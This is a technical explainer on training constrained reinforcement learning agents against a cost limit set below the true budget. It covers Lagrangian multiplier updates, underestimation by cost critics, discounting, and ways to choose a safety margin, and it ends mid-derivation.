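# Training reinforcement learning agents against a cost limit below the true budget

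## What it means to train below the cost budget

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward over a whole run, called an episode. When some behaviour does harm, using reward alone is awkward because the designer must decide beforehand how much reward to deduct for, say, a collision. Safe reinforcement learning records the harm as a second number, called the cost, and limits it.

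The algorithm works with an estimate of the cost, which can be too low. Practitioners therefore often train against a stricter limit than the true budget and hope that the gap covers the error. This is reasonable if the error stays about as large as it was when they chose the gap. It is less obviously reasonable when training searches for behaviour with high reward and low *estimated* cost, because that search can also find behaviour whose cost the algorithm underestimates.

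### The constrained problem

As an example, a small robot drives to one goal after another across a floor with hazards on it. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step in contact with a hazard adds one unit of cost, and the limit is an average of 25 units per episode. These numbers come from common benchmarks. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses 1,000-step episodes in Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks, with a limit of 25 for the simplest robot. *Formal Language Constraints for Markov Decision Processes* (2019) uses the same limit in Safety Gym, and *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022) sets it for 9 of the 16 tasks in a similar suite.

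Researchers write such a problem as a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward function $r$, a cost function $c$ and a limit $d$. A policy $\pi$ gives, for every state, a probability for each action. The task is to find

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{999}c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d,$$

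where $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost of an episode. The limit $d$, here 25, is the true budget: the largest expected cost per episode that the deployed policy may incur.

### Lagrangian training

The usual way to solve the problem is to fold the constraint into the objective with a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard form:

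$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

For a given $\lambda$ the policy maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. If the resulting cost exceeds the limit, $\lambda$ rises and cost weighs more in the next round; if it lies below the limit, $\lambda$ falls, though never under zero. Stooke and colleagues write the update as

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+K\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

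with a step size $K$. With $K=0.01$, a measured cost of 35 raises $\lambda$ by 0.1 and a measured cost of 20 lowers it by 0.05. Only at 25 does it stand still. A high final value means, as *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) puts it, that the agent gives up a lot of reward to keep cost down.

*Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) points out that training the policy to convergence for every value of $\lambda$ may take far too much computation, so algorithms instead alternate between a policy step and a multiplier step. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022) adds that the policy has to change on the faster timescale. Because the multiplier lags, the policy can exceed the cost limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect, and then stay below the limit while the penalty wears off. Stooke and colleagues saw oscillation or slow-settling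 overshoot in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. A run that stops at an arbitrary moment can therefore end above the limit even if every cost measurement was perfect.

The algorithm trains two neural networks to guide the policy step. The reward critic predicts the discounted future reward of taking an action in a given state, and the cost critic predicts the discounted future cost. (Discounting shrinks a quantity by a constant factor for every step of delay.) Some earlier methods trained one critic on the weighted sum of reward and cost. Stooke and colleagues train separate critics because $\lambda$ may change quickly, which would leave a critic of the sum out of date.

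### Where the cost estimate comes from

On-policy algorithms learn only from data that the current policy just produced. Gronauer's runs on the larger robots collect a fresh batch of 64,000 steps, or 64 full episodes of 1,000 steps, for each policy update. To update the multiplier, the algorithm can average the cost of those episodes, as Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) do in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. This average is noisy but unbiased. If the costs of single episodes have a standard deviation of 20 units, the mean of 64 has a standard error of 2.5.

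Off-policy algorithms store old experience and learn from it repeatedly, so they need far fewer steps in the environment, which matters when steps are expensive or dangerous. But the stored episodes only show the costs of earlier policies. The critic has to estimate the current policy's cost, and its estimate can be wrong because the stored data may barely cover that policy's actions. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) give this estimation error as the reason most Lagrangian methods are on-policy by design, and they find that a plain off-policy version severely underestimates cost.

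The same paper explains why an error in cost does more damage than an equal error in reward. A reward critic that is 10 units too high everywhere still ranks the actions correctly. But the multiplier update compares cost with an absolute number, so if the cost critic is 10 units too low everywhere, a policy with a true cost of 35 is treated as if its cost were 25. The multiplier then stays the same or falls when it should rise.

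Some off-policy methods update the multiplier from the cost of completed episodes instead of the critic's predictions. This solves only half of the problem, because the policy update still relies on the critic. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a case with a budget of 25 and a multiplier updated this way. Nothing stopped the policy update from pushing predicted cost ever lower, and the cost critic's output fell to about −800, although the possible range was 0 to 100. The return collapsed too. The remedy was to floor the critic at zero, which rules out negative predictions but still allows the critic to predict zero cost when the true cost is positive.

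### Budget, training limit and back-off

The training limit is the limit that the algorithm enforces during training. The back-off $b$, or margin, is the amount by which it lies below the true budget. Write $\hat J_C$ for the estimated expected cost. Without a back-off the algorithm enforces

$$\hat J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

and with one it enforces

$$\hat J_C(\pi)\le d-b.$$

With $b=5$ the robot trains against 20 and deploys against 25. (Notation varies: Zhang and colleagues use $b$ for the limit itself.)

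Let the cost error be $e(\pi)=J_C(\pi)-\hat J_C(\pi)$, which is positive when the estimate is too low. A policy that meets the training limit has a true cost of at most $d-b+e(\pi)$, so the back-off guarantees that the policy stays within the true budget exactly when $e(\pi)\le b$. This condition is hard to check because it applies to the final policy. If an engineer measures an error of 3 halfway through training and sets $b=5$, the final policy's error could still exceed 5.

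A constant back-off also leaves the policy gradient unchanged for any given $\lambda$, because the term $\lambda(d-b)$ does not depend on the policy. It affects training only through the multiplier, which now rises whenever the cost estimate exceeds 20 instead of 25. If the estimate misses a kind of harm altogether, a higher $\lambda$ increases the penalty on the costs that the critic does capture but does not directly reduce the harm it misses.

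Higher reward usually comes with higher cost, because the shortest route to the goal passes the hazards. A policy whose estimated cost is below the limit can therefore usually earn more reward by accepting more cost, so training raises its estimated cost until it reaches the limit. The true cost then equals the limit plus the error in the cost estimate. Without a back-off, meaning a training limit set below the true budget, any underestimate causes a violation of the same size.

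Gronauer's results fit this picture fairly well. An algorithm that ignored cost ended at 2.5 to 39 times the limit. Among the 64 results for the four constrained algorithms, each an average over four runs, 28 lie between 0.9 and 1.0 times the limit and 12 lie above it. The other 24 lie lower, some far lower, so policies tend towards the limit but do not always end near it. The table somewhat exaggerates this tendency because it lists, for each algorithm and task, the settings with the best return among those that kept to the limit, and selecting by return favours policies that use their full budget.

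The back-off may also serve more than one purpose. Stooke and colleagues mention that constraints "may include a safety margin" as a reason to tolerate some violations in exchange for reward. But if oscillation has already used up a margin of 5, none of it is left to cover the critic's error.

### Expected cost and violation rate

The constraint above concerns an average over episodes. Many people who ask for a safe robot have something else in mind, namely that few episodes go over 25. The share of episodes that break the budget is the violation rate, and the average says little about it:

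- A robot that spends 24 units in every episode has an expected cost of 24 and a violation rate of zero.
- A robot that spends nothing in four episodes out of five and 120 in the fifth also averages 24, with a violation rate of 20%.
- A robot that spends 26 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth averages 23.4, and breaks the budget 90% of the time.

A policy can meet its cost budget in expectation and still take isolated unsafe actions, as *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates expected, probabilistic and state-wise limits, the last of which apply at every step. A limit on expected cost rules out violations only when the budget is zero. Under the definition in *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints* (2020), an episode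 costs nothing exactly when no state in it breaks the requirement, so an expected cost of zero means a violation rate of zero.

The two goals need different margins. For the expected cost, $b$ has to cover the cost error and any oscillation left at the end of training, so it could be zero with a perfect estimate and a settled policy. For the violation rate, a perfect estimate is not enough, because a policy with an expected cost of exactly 25 and a symmetric spread around it exceeds the budget in about half of its episodes. The margin needed then depends on the spread. If only the average is known, Markov's inequality caps the share of episodes that reach 25 units at $J_C/25$, so guaranteeing a rate of 5% would require an expected cost of 1.25, a back-off of 23.75. If the distribution of episode costs is known, a much smaller margin is usually enough.

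Wu and colleagues use both measures in one paper. They judge simulated robots by average cost and an advertising system by how often it missed the returns promised to advertisers. In the fourth week, the five methods they compared missed those returns 17% to 23% of the time.

### From episode units to critic units

Every unit of cost counts equally toward a budget of 25, whenever it occurs. A cost critic instead weights a unit $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, commonly 0.99. At that setting, a collision that costs one unit counts as 0.37 if it is 100 steps ahead and less than 0.01 if it is 500 steps ahead. Either the critic's estimate or the budget must therefore be converted before the two can be compared.

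If cost falls evenly over an episode of $H$ steps, each step costs $d/H$ on average and the discounted sum is

$$d_{\text{critic}}=\frac{d}{H}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma^{H}}{1-\gamma}.$$

For the robot, the budget in critic units is $0.025\times 100=2.5$. The back-off shrinks by the same factor of ten, so 5 units per episode become 0.5 and the training limit of 20 becomes 2.0. Without the conversion, a back-off of 5 would be twice the whole budget. The factor also depends on episode length. For the 250-step episodes of some of Gronauer's tasks, the same 25 units become 9.2.

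*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) applies this formula at every step to the remaining budget and time. A robot that has incurred 20 of its 25 units of cost by step 500 has 5 left for the next 500 steps, or about 1.0 in critic units. This corrects for past costs but still assumes that any further cost will be spread evenly over the remaining steps.

The conversion fails when cost bunches up early or late, and the direction of the failure depends on where the algorithm evaluates the critic. The textbook definition takes the discounted cost from the first state of the episode. Wu and colleagues average the critic over the states that the policy visits, and *SafeRL-Kit* averages over stored data. For an episode that costs 25 units in total and really ends at step 1,000, the arithmetic gives:

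| When the 25 units fall | Critic units, from the first state | Critic units, averaged over all steps |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| In the first 100 steps | 15.8 | 0.9 |
| In the last 100 steps | 0.002 | 2.5 |

If the algorithm enforces a limit of 2.5 from the first state, a robot whose hazards all lie near the start can incur only about 4 units of cost per episode, while one whose hazards lie near the end effectively has no limit. If the algorithm instead enforces the limit on the average over all steps, late costs are counted correctly, but early ones are so underweighted that it admits about 67 units, which a back-off of 0.5 cannot offset.

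The simplest fix is to use the undiscounted cost of whole episodes both as the constraint and as the input to the multiplier, as Stooke and colleagues do. If the method has to use the critic, the ratio of discounted to undiscounted cost can be computed from recorded episodes, but it changes when the policy's behavior changes. *SaFormer* (2023) provides weak evidence that the choice between discounted and undiscounted cost matters in practice, since all the comparison methods violated the constraint under an undiscounted limit. However, its discounted and undiscounted tests used different thresholds, so the discount may not be the only cause.

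There are several ways to choose $b$. A fixed offset subtracts the same amount from the budget throughout training. A disagreement margin grows where the predictions of several trained cost critics differ, as in the method of Wu and colleagues. A margin based on spread grows when episode costs vary widely, and one based on past violations grows when recent episodes have exceeded the budget. Tuning to a violation rate means adjusting the training limit until the measured share of episodes over the budget falls to a chosen target.

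## Measuring how far true cost exceeds the estimate

Before choosing the back-off $b$, an engineer needs to know what can raise the true cost above the training limit, and which of these causes they would find by testing the policy.

### Sources of excess cost

The simplest test is to freeze the policy after training and run new episodes with it, called fresh rollouts. These detect only some causes of excess cost.

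| Source | How it raises the true cost | Do fresh rollouts reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Critic bias | The critic predicts too little cost, so training accepts a policy that costs too much | Yes, by comparison with the critic's predictions |
| Multiplier oscillation | Training stops while the cost is on an upswing | For this policy, yes; the size of the swing, no |
| Sampling noise | A lucky batch of training episodes makes the cost look low | Yes, with enough episodes |
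| Differences between seeds | The same code with other random numbers ends at a costlier policy | No; this takes several training runs |
| Changes between training and deployment | The deployed robot meets other conditions or acts differently | Only if the rollouts run under deployment conditions |
| Misspecified cost | The cost function fails to charge for some of the harm | No |

The cost oscillates because the usual multiplier update is a form of what Stooke and colleagues describe as integral control. The multiplier adds up past violations, so it peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. Suppose the cost follows a sine wave, 10 units either side of a training limit of 20. A run that stops at a random moment then has a one in three chance of ending above the true budget of 25, and ruling that out would take a back-off of 10, which means a training limit of 15. Rollouts of the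 last policy measure the cost only at the point where training stopped, so to see the swing, the engineer has to evaluate a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training.

The size of the swing depends on the task. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark, found pronounced oscillation in highly random navigation tasks, but in its velocity tasks every safe algorithm kept average cost within the limit. Lagrangian methods oscillated more than methods that project each policy update back into the permitted set. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes instability as a widely recognized difficulty even with a single multiplier, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another controller to damp it. Damping the oscillation often sacrifices less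 return than widening the margin. On one task with a four-legged robot, Stooke and colleagues added a term proportional to the current violation, which reduced most of the oscillation to the noise level and kept returns fairly high.

A large test of one policy looks so precise that it is easy to overlook differences between seeds. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained each method ten times on their robot tasks but only once on their driving tasks, which took too long to repeat. They ran 2,000 test episodes per driving scenario. Their method's 12 collisions at the intersection give a good estimate for that one trained policy, but very little information about what a second training run would produce.

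Costs logged during training can't replace fresh rollouts, at least for off-policy methods. As Li and colleagues point out, an on-policy method has the same cost in training and in testing, but an off-policy method may collect its data with a separate exploration policy that won't be deployed. If the real floor is more slippery than the simulated one, only episodes on the real floor will show the difference.

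The excess is hardest to measure when the cost function is misspecified. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that their simulators supply noise-free costs, while real costs may be noisy and may not reflect how costly a state truly is. If a robot's cost function counts contact with hazards but ignores lamps, the recorded cost will leave out every lamp the robot breaks, no matter how many rollouts are run. Someone has to look at what happened in the episodes and compare it with the recorded cost.

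### Why the critic errs low

Noise in a critic might seem harmless if it averages out to zero. It stops averaging out once the agent uses the estimates to choose. Take a state in which $N$ actions all have the same true cost $q$. The critic's estimate for action $i$ is $q+\varepsilon_i$, where the errors are independent and normal with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each estimate is right on average. An agent that picks the lowest one, however, tends to pick an action whose error happens to be negative:

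$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_i\,(q+\varepsilon_i)\Big]=q-m_N\,\sigma,$$

where $m_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ independent standard normal draws.

For two actions the calculation is short. The smaller of two numbers $x$ and $y$ equals $\tfrac12(x+y)-\tfrac12|x-y|$. The first term averages $q$. The difference $x-y$ is normal with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt2$, so its absolute value averages $2\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, and half of that is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi\approx0.56\sigma$. Larger $N$ needs numerical integration:

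| Equally costly actions | Expected underestimate |
|---|---|
| 2 | $0.56\sigma$ |
| 10 | $1.54\sigma$ |
| 100 | $2.51\sigma$ |

Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts it at about two standard deviations for 30 options. It affects engineers as well as agents. Suppose an engineer tests ten equally costly checkpoints on 64 episodes each, with the standard error of 2.5 units from the earlier example, and keeps the one with the lowest average. That average is about 3.8 units too low, even though the ten measurements were unbiased. The engineer can correct for this by testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes.

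The example exaggerates the bias in some respects. If one of two actions truly costs $2\sigma$ more than the other, the agent rarely confuses them, and the average underestimate for the chosen action drops from $0.56\sigma$ to $0.21\sigma$. Errors shared by all actions don't affect which one the agent chooses, so the bias halves if every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.75. A neural network's errors for neighbouring actions are surely correlated, and a robot with continuous controls doesn't have a countable set of actions, so the table can't be used to set a margin.

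The agent also does not minimize cost alone. It maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost. Let the estimated rewards of the $N$ actions vary independently with standard deviation $\tau$. The expected underestimate for the chosen action becomes

$$m_N\,\sigma\cdot\frac{\lambda\sigma}{\sqrt{\tau^2+\lambda^2\sigma^2}}.$$

At $\lambda=0$ the gap is zero, because cost plays no part in the choice. When $\lambda\sigma=\tau$ it is 71% of the full value, or $1.09\sigma$ for ten actions. This is a problem for back-offs, because a stricter training limit works by raising $\lambda$, which makes the agent favor actions with underestimated cost more strongly.

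### How bootstrapping passes the bias on

A critic usually learns by bootstrapping, which means that its training targets contain its own predictions. For a step with cost $c$ that leads to state $s'$, where the policy takes action $a'$, the target is

$$y=c+\gamma\,\hat Q_C(s',a').$$

If the critic's cost prediction for the next action is too low, the target for the current action is also too low, so the critic learns to underestimate that action's cost as well. The same then happens one step earlier.

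Let $\beta$ be the underestimate that selection adds at each step and $e$ the total underestimate for a chosen action. The target inherits $\gamma e$ from the next step and selection adds $\beta$, so

$$e=\beta+\gamma e\quad\Longrightarrow\quad e=\frac{\beta}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, the total is 100 times the error from a single step. For the robot with a budget of 2.5 in critic units, a bias of 0.01 per step grows to 1.0, which corresponds to 10 units per episode if cost is spread evenly over the episode. This is a worst case, since it assumes that every step adds the same bias and that the critic fits its targets exactly. A critic trained on the summed costs of complete episodes avoids this accumulation.

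Wu et al. and Gao et al. both explain underestimation this way. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025) extends the explanation to offline reinforcement learning, where the algorithm trains on a fixed dataset. The problem is worse there because the agent never takes the action that looks low-cost, so it never observes the cost that would correct the estimate.

One gap remains between this account and the algorithms in use. In most of them the target contains no explicit minimum; the policy changes by small gradient steps, and the critic follows. Gao and colleagues fill the gap with an argument from TD3, an algorithm that counters the mirror-image problem of overestimated reward. Consider the part of the update that lowers cost. Let $\pi$ be the policy that a small step would produce with the true cost function $Q_C$, and $\hat\pi$ the policy that the same step produces with the estimate $\hat Q_C$.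 Then, on average over states,

$$\hat Q_C(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\hat Q_C(\pi)\;\le\;Q_C(\pi)\;\le\;Q_C(\hat\pi).$$

The outer two inequalities hold because each policy does at least as well as the other on the function used to produce it. The middle one is an assumption that the critic does not overestimate the cost of $\pi$ to begin with. If it does, the conclusion may not hold, so we need to measure whether a given critic underestimates the cost.

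### Comparing the critic with fresh episodes

The measurement itself is simple, though several details can spoil it.

1. Freeze the policy and the critic.
2. Run new episodes under the conditions of interest. At each step, record the state, the action, the cost and the critic's prediction.
3. For each recorded step $t$, compute the discounted cost that actually followed, $G_t=\sum_k\gamma^k c_{t+k}$, with the critic's own discount factor.
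4. Average $G_t-\hat Q_C(s_t,a_t)$. A positive result means that the critic underestimates cost.
5. Separately, average the undiscounted cost of whole episodes and compare it with the true budget.

Both quantities in step 4 must be on the same scale. Gao and colleagues, for example, normalize costs in their implementation, and an engineer who didn't undo this would measure the effect of normalization along with the bias. Published plots usually show the estimate minus the true value, so underestimation appears below zero, whereas it makes $e$ positive.

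If a critic ignores the time limit and predicts cost as though the episode continued, its estimates will look too high near the end, because the recording stops before all the predicted cost is incurred. Excluding the last 300 steps as starting points keeps the discount weight missing from the recorded cost below 5% at $\gamma=0.99$.

Steps within an episode depend on one another, so the engineer has to calculate the standard error from the spread across episodes. Suppose the engineer measures from the first state, and the difference between actual and predicted discounted cost has a standard deviation of 3 critic units. With 100 episodes, the 95% interval is about ±0.6, which is wider than the back-off of 0.5 being checked. With 1,000 episodes, it shrinks to about ±0.19.

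Wu and colleagues tested SAC-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to soft actor-critic, a standard off-policy algorithm. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted costs and subtracted this average from the critic's estimate. On both example tasks, the critic severely underestimated cost and the policy kept to the limit poorly.

Gao and colleagues tested two on-policy algorithms, which learn from data collected by the current policy, and ran 1,000 episodes per measurement. The PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues adjusts its multiplier according to the constraint violation's current size, its growth and its sum over time. Constrained policy optimization (CPO) enforces the constraint in each policy update and limits how far the update may move the policy. Both algorithms consistently underestimated cost across the environments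 tested. So on-policy data does not guarantee an unbiased critic, even though it gives an unbiased average of episode costs.

Together the two experiments are good evidence that underestimation is common, but they say less about its size. Both papers plot the bias for particular tasks, so an engineer cannot reuse a value of $b$ from them on another task. The experiments also don't isolate the cause. Selection over noisy estimates would produce underestimation, but so would a critic that lags behind a policy whose cost is rising. Gao and colleagues also trained two cost critics and used the higher prediction, which directly counters selection and reduced the bias but did not remove it. They attribute the remaining bias to correlation between the two networks, which is plausible, but a second cause would also leave some bias.

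Rare costs may be such a cause, because a network trained on few collisions tends to predict few. Li and colleagues compared critics' cost estimates with the costs recorded in test episodes on five navigation tasks, with a cost limit of 10 and ten training runs per method. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the policies exceeded the limit. Later, the comparison methods, several of which already correct for underestimation, became either too conservative or unstable. The error can thus change in size and even in sign during a single run, so measuring it halfway through does not establish its value at the end.

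### Measured cost or critic cost in the multiplier update

The effect of critic bias on the final cost depends on whether the algorithm updates the multiplier using measured episode costs or the critic's estimates. With a true budget of 25 and a back-off of 5, the training limit is 20. If the critic's estimates are 8 units too low everywhere, an algorithm that uses measured costs still settles at a true cost of 20, apart from noise and oscillation, while one that uses the estimates settles at an estimated cost of 20 and a true cost of 28. Near the limit, even an error of one or two units can move the multiplier the wrong way.

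Critic bias can still distort the policy gradient when costs are measured, unless the error is the same for every action. Suppose the critic predicts only half the true cost of a shortcut past the hazards. The penalty on the shortcut is then half what it should be, the measured cost stays high, and the multiplier rises until the robot has cut enough cost elsewhere. The robot may end up within the limit but earn less reward than it could have. If the critic predicts no cost at all for the shortcut, no multiplier makes the robot avoid it. If the shortcut alone then costs more than 20 units, the multiplier keeps rising and the policy stays over the limit, although this failure is visible in the training log.

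Published algorithms fall on both sides, and some combine the two kinds of number:

| Algorithm | What it compares with the limit | Does a uniform critic error enter the comparison? |
|---|---|---|
| PID Lagrangian, Stooke and colleagues | Measured, undiscounted episode cost | No |
| CPO, as Gao and colleagues set it out | Sampled cost of the current policy, plus a critic-based prediction of how the next step changes it | No, because a constant has no gradient |
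| PID variant of the method by Gao and colleagues | Sampled cost plus a critic-based correction | In part |
| Off-policy method of Wu and colleagues | Critic prediction plus a disagreement term, averaged over stored data | Yes |
| Navigation version of the method by Li and colleagues | Critic's estimate of the average cost in the worst share of outcomes | Yes |

Li and colleagues take the last of these from an earlier algorithm, Worst-Case SAC. Their method also uses measured costs, but it uses those in recent data to adjust how boldly the agent explores.

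The table affects how to interpret the evidence from Gao and colleagues, because both unmodified algorithms they tested compare a sampled cost with the limit. A critic that is 10 units too low therefore does not by itself put the policy 10 units over budget. If underestimation is a key cause of violations, as they claim, it must act by distorting the gradients. The claim has some support, since violations fell when they added an extra cost near remembered unsafe states. In the critic-based method of Wu and colleagues, underestimation leads directly to violations, so the back-off has to cover the critic's full bias.

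In that method it has to cover something more. The pseudocode averages the critic's output over states and actions from the replay buffer, the store of past experience, and earlier policies produced much of that experience. Even a perfect critic would then report the cost of a mixture of situations that the current policy may no longer visit. An engineer can separate the two errors by averaging the critic once over fresh episodes and once over the buffer:

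$$\underbrace{J-\hat Q_{\text{buffer}}}_{\text{total error}}=\underbrace{\big(J-\hat Q_{\text{fresh}}\big)}_{\text{critic bias}}+\underbrace{\big(\hat Q_{\text{fresh}}-\hat Q_{\text{buffer}}\big)}_{\text{old data}},$$

where $J$ is the actual discounted cost, averaged over the steps of the fresh episodes. If $J$ is 3.0, the critic averages 2.6 on the fresh episodes and 2.3 on the buffer, then critic bias accounts for 0.4 and old data for 0.3. The total of 0.7 corresponds to roughly 7 units per episode when cost falls evenly. A back-off of 5 would miss that, and so would an engineer who compared the critic with fresh episodes alone and found an error of only 4.

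## Choosing a fixed offset

To set a fixed offset $b$, the engineer needs to know how far earlier runs ended above the limit they trained against.

### The pilot-run procedure

1. Train one or more pilot policies with the training limit equal to the true budget.
2. Freeze them, run fresh episodes under deployment conditions, and average the undiscounted cost of whole episodes.
3. Subtract the training limit from this average. The difference is the excess.
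4. Add an allowance for sampling error in the average.
5. Use the sum as $b$, subtract it from the true budget, and train again from scratch.

Suppose the robot's budget is 25 and the pilots end 3 units above it, at 28. The average comes from 100 episodes whose costs have a standard deviation of 15, so its standard error is $15/\sqrt{100}=1.5$. A one-sided 95% allowance is 1.645 standard errors, or about 2.5:

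$$b=3+2.5=5.5,\qquad d-b=19.5.$$

The allowance is one-sided because only an underestimate of the excess does harm. If the new run also ends 3 above its limit, its true cost will be 22.5. The other 2.5 units are the allowance, in case the pilots' real excess was larger than the test showed. Quadrupling the number of test episodes halves the allowance, which here would let the robot incur about 1.2 more units of cost.

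The excess includes the critic's error, the effect of old data in the replay buffer, and any swing in the cost when training stopped, so the engineer doesn't have to measure these separately. It doesn't include harm that the cost function fails to record.

The allowance of 2.5 covers noise between episodes but not differences between training runs, which can be larger. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, report a final cost of 36.2 ± 5.0 over five seeds for a standard Lagrangian algorithm on a task with a limit of 35. Suppose five pilots, each tested on 100 episodes, end at −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7 units above the limit. The mean excess is again 3, but the standard deviation between runs is 3.2. If the excesses are normally distributed, covering a sixth run with 95% confidence takes an allowance of

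$$2.13\times3.16\times\sqrt{1+\tfrac15}\approx7.4,$$

where 2.13 comes from the $t$ distribution with four degrees of freedom. The training limit would then be 14.6 instead of 19.5. An engineer who can afford to test the retrained policy and discard it if it fails may prefer the smaller allowance.

The procedure measures the excess cost at a limit of 25 and applies it at a lower limit, so it works only if the excess stays the same. The excess may change because a stricter limit makes the agent more strongly favour actions whose costs it underestimates, so it needs to be measured again on the retrained policy.

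### How low the training limit can go

Let $J_{\min}$ be the lowest expected cost that any policy can reach. The constraint has a solution only if $d-b\ge J_{\min}$, which gives an upper bound on the offset:

$$b\le d-J_{\min}.$$

If the floor is so crowded that every policy has a cost of at least 21, no policy can meet a limit of 19.5. The multiplier then keeps rising until the penalty far outweighs the reward, and the agent minimizes cost alone. To estimate $J_{\min}$, the engineer can train a policy on cost without reward. The result may be somewhat too high, since training might not find the lowest-cost policy. For an algorithm that compares the critic's estimate with the limit, the relevant minimum is the lowest *estimated* cost. If the critic underestimates cost, an impossible limit can look attainable.

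In practice, the agent often stops earning reward well before the limit reaches this bound, because a robot can avoid all cost by standing still away from the hazards. Li, Ruan and Geng normally set higher limits for harder tasks: 20 for driving to a goal (Goal), 35 for pushing a box to a target (Push) and 40 for pressing the right button among moving obstacles (Button). They also ran all three tasks with a limit of 20. The results below are for PPO-Lag, the Lagrangian version of a widely used on-policy algorithm, trained on the true cost.

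| Task | Limit | Return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 36.2 |
| Push | 20 | 1.81 | 19.8 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 38.3 |
| Button | 20 | 2.62 | 18.5 |

The paper describes this as a collapse to near-zero returns and warns that tight limits make complex tasks infeasible. The agent did lose most of its return, keeping 38% on Push and 29% on Button. But both policies met the limit of 20, so the limit was not below the lowest attainable cost. On Button, another method in the same comparison reduced its cost to 3.4, with a return of −2.7. With a true budget of 40, an offset of 20 on Button satisfies the formal bound but leaves an agent that rarely completes the task. The useful upper bound on $b$ is therefore $d$ minus the lowest cost at which the return is still acceptable, and finding it takes a few pilot runs at lower limits.

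### Offsets tried on a learned cost

Li, Ruan and Geng also tested fixed offsets directly. In their setting, the designer has no cost function and learns one from human comparisons of episodes. This is usually done with the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two episodes' costs into the probability that a person prefers one of them. In the robot tasks, a program with access to the true costs made the comparisons instead of people. PPO-BT, an agent trained on a cost learned this way, ended at a true cost of 27.0 on Goal, where the limit is 20. They then trained it against limits of 20, 18, 15 and 10. Under the pilot-run rule, subtracting the excess of 7 from the true limit gives a training limit of 13 before any allowance, which is between the two lowest limits they tried.

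Lower limits reduced the true cost but gave a worse balance of return and cost than the paper's own method. The paper raises two objections to the offset. First, people who label episodes as safe or unsafe never state the limit as a number, so the engineer has nothing to subtract the offset from. This is a serious problem for learned constraints, but not for a robot with a stated budget of 25. Second, the paper argues that an offset shifts the whole distribution of estimated costs without correcting its shape. The true costs have a long right tail, while the learned ones are roughly symmetric. For a limit on expected cost, a shift of the right size corrects the average, but the wrong shape can still mislead the policy update and change the size of the shift that the next policy needs.

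Their own method has a similar setting that needs tuning, a positive value $\delta$. The method pushes the learned cost of unsafe episodes above $\delta$, whereas the standard method pushes it above zero.

| Starting value of $\delta$ | True cost on Goal (limit 20) | True cost on Push (limit 35) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.1 | 42.5 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 40.3 |
| 1 | 18.5 | 34.9 |
| 2 | 16.5 | 30.9 |

A value of 1 worked on both tasks, which is a point in its favour because a fixed offset in cost units usually has to change with the task.

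The runs with a uniform limit also give a rough check on whether the excess stays constant. On Push, PPO-BT ended 6.9 above a limit of 35 and 8.2 above a limit of 20. On Button, its excess fell from 10.8 at a limit of 40 to 5.7 at a limit of 20. An offset measured at the higher limit would have been slightly too small on Push and about twice the necessary size on Button. This is weak evidence about fixed offsets in general, because the safety labels depend on the limit, so the learned cost function changed too, and because the differences are no larger than the variation between seeds at the original limits.

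### Why a constant margin works in theory

The multiplier update from the first section shows how a constant margin turns a small violation into none. With a training limit of $d-b$ and an estimated cost of $J_C(\pi_t)-e_t$ at update $t$, each update gives

$$\lambda_{t+1}\ge\lambda_t+K\big(J_C(\pi_t)-e_t-d+b\big).$$

The inequality holds because flooring the multiplier at zero can only raise it. Start from $\lambda_1=0$, add up $T$ updates and rearrange:

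$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_C(\pi_t)-d\big)\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{K}-Tb+\sum_{t=1}^{T}e_t.$$

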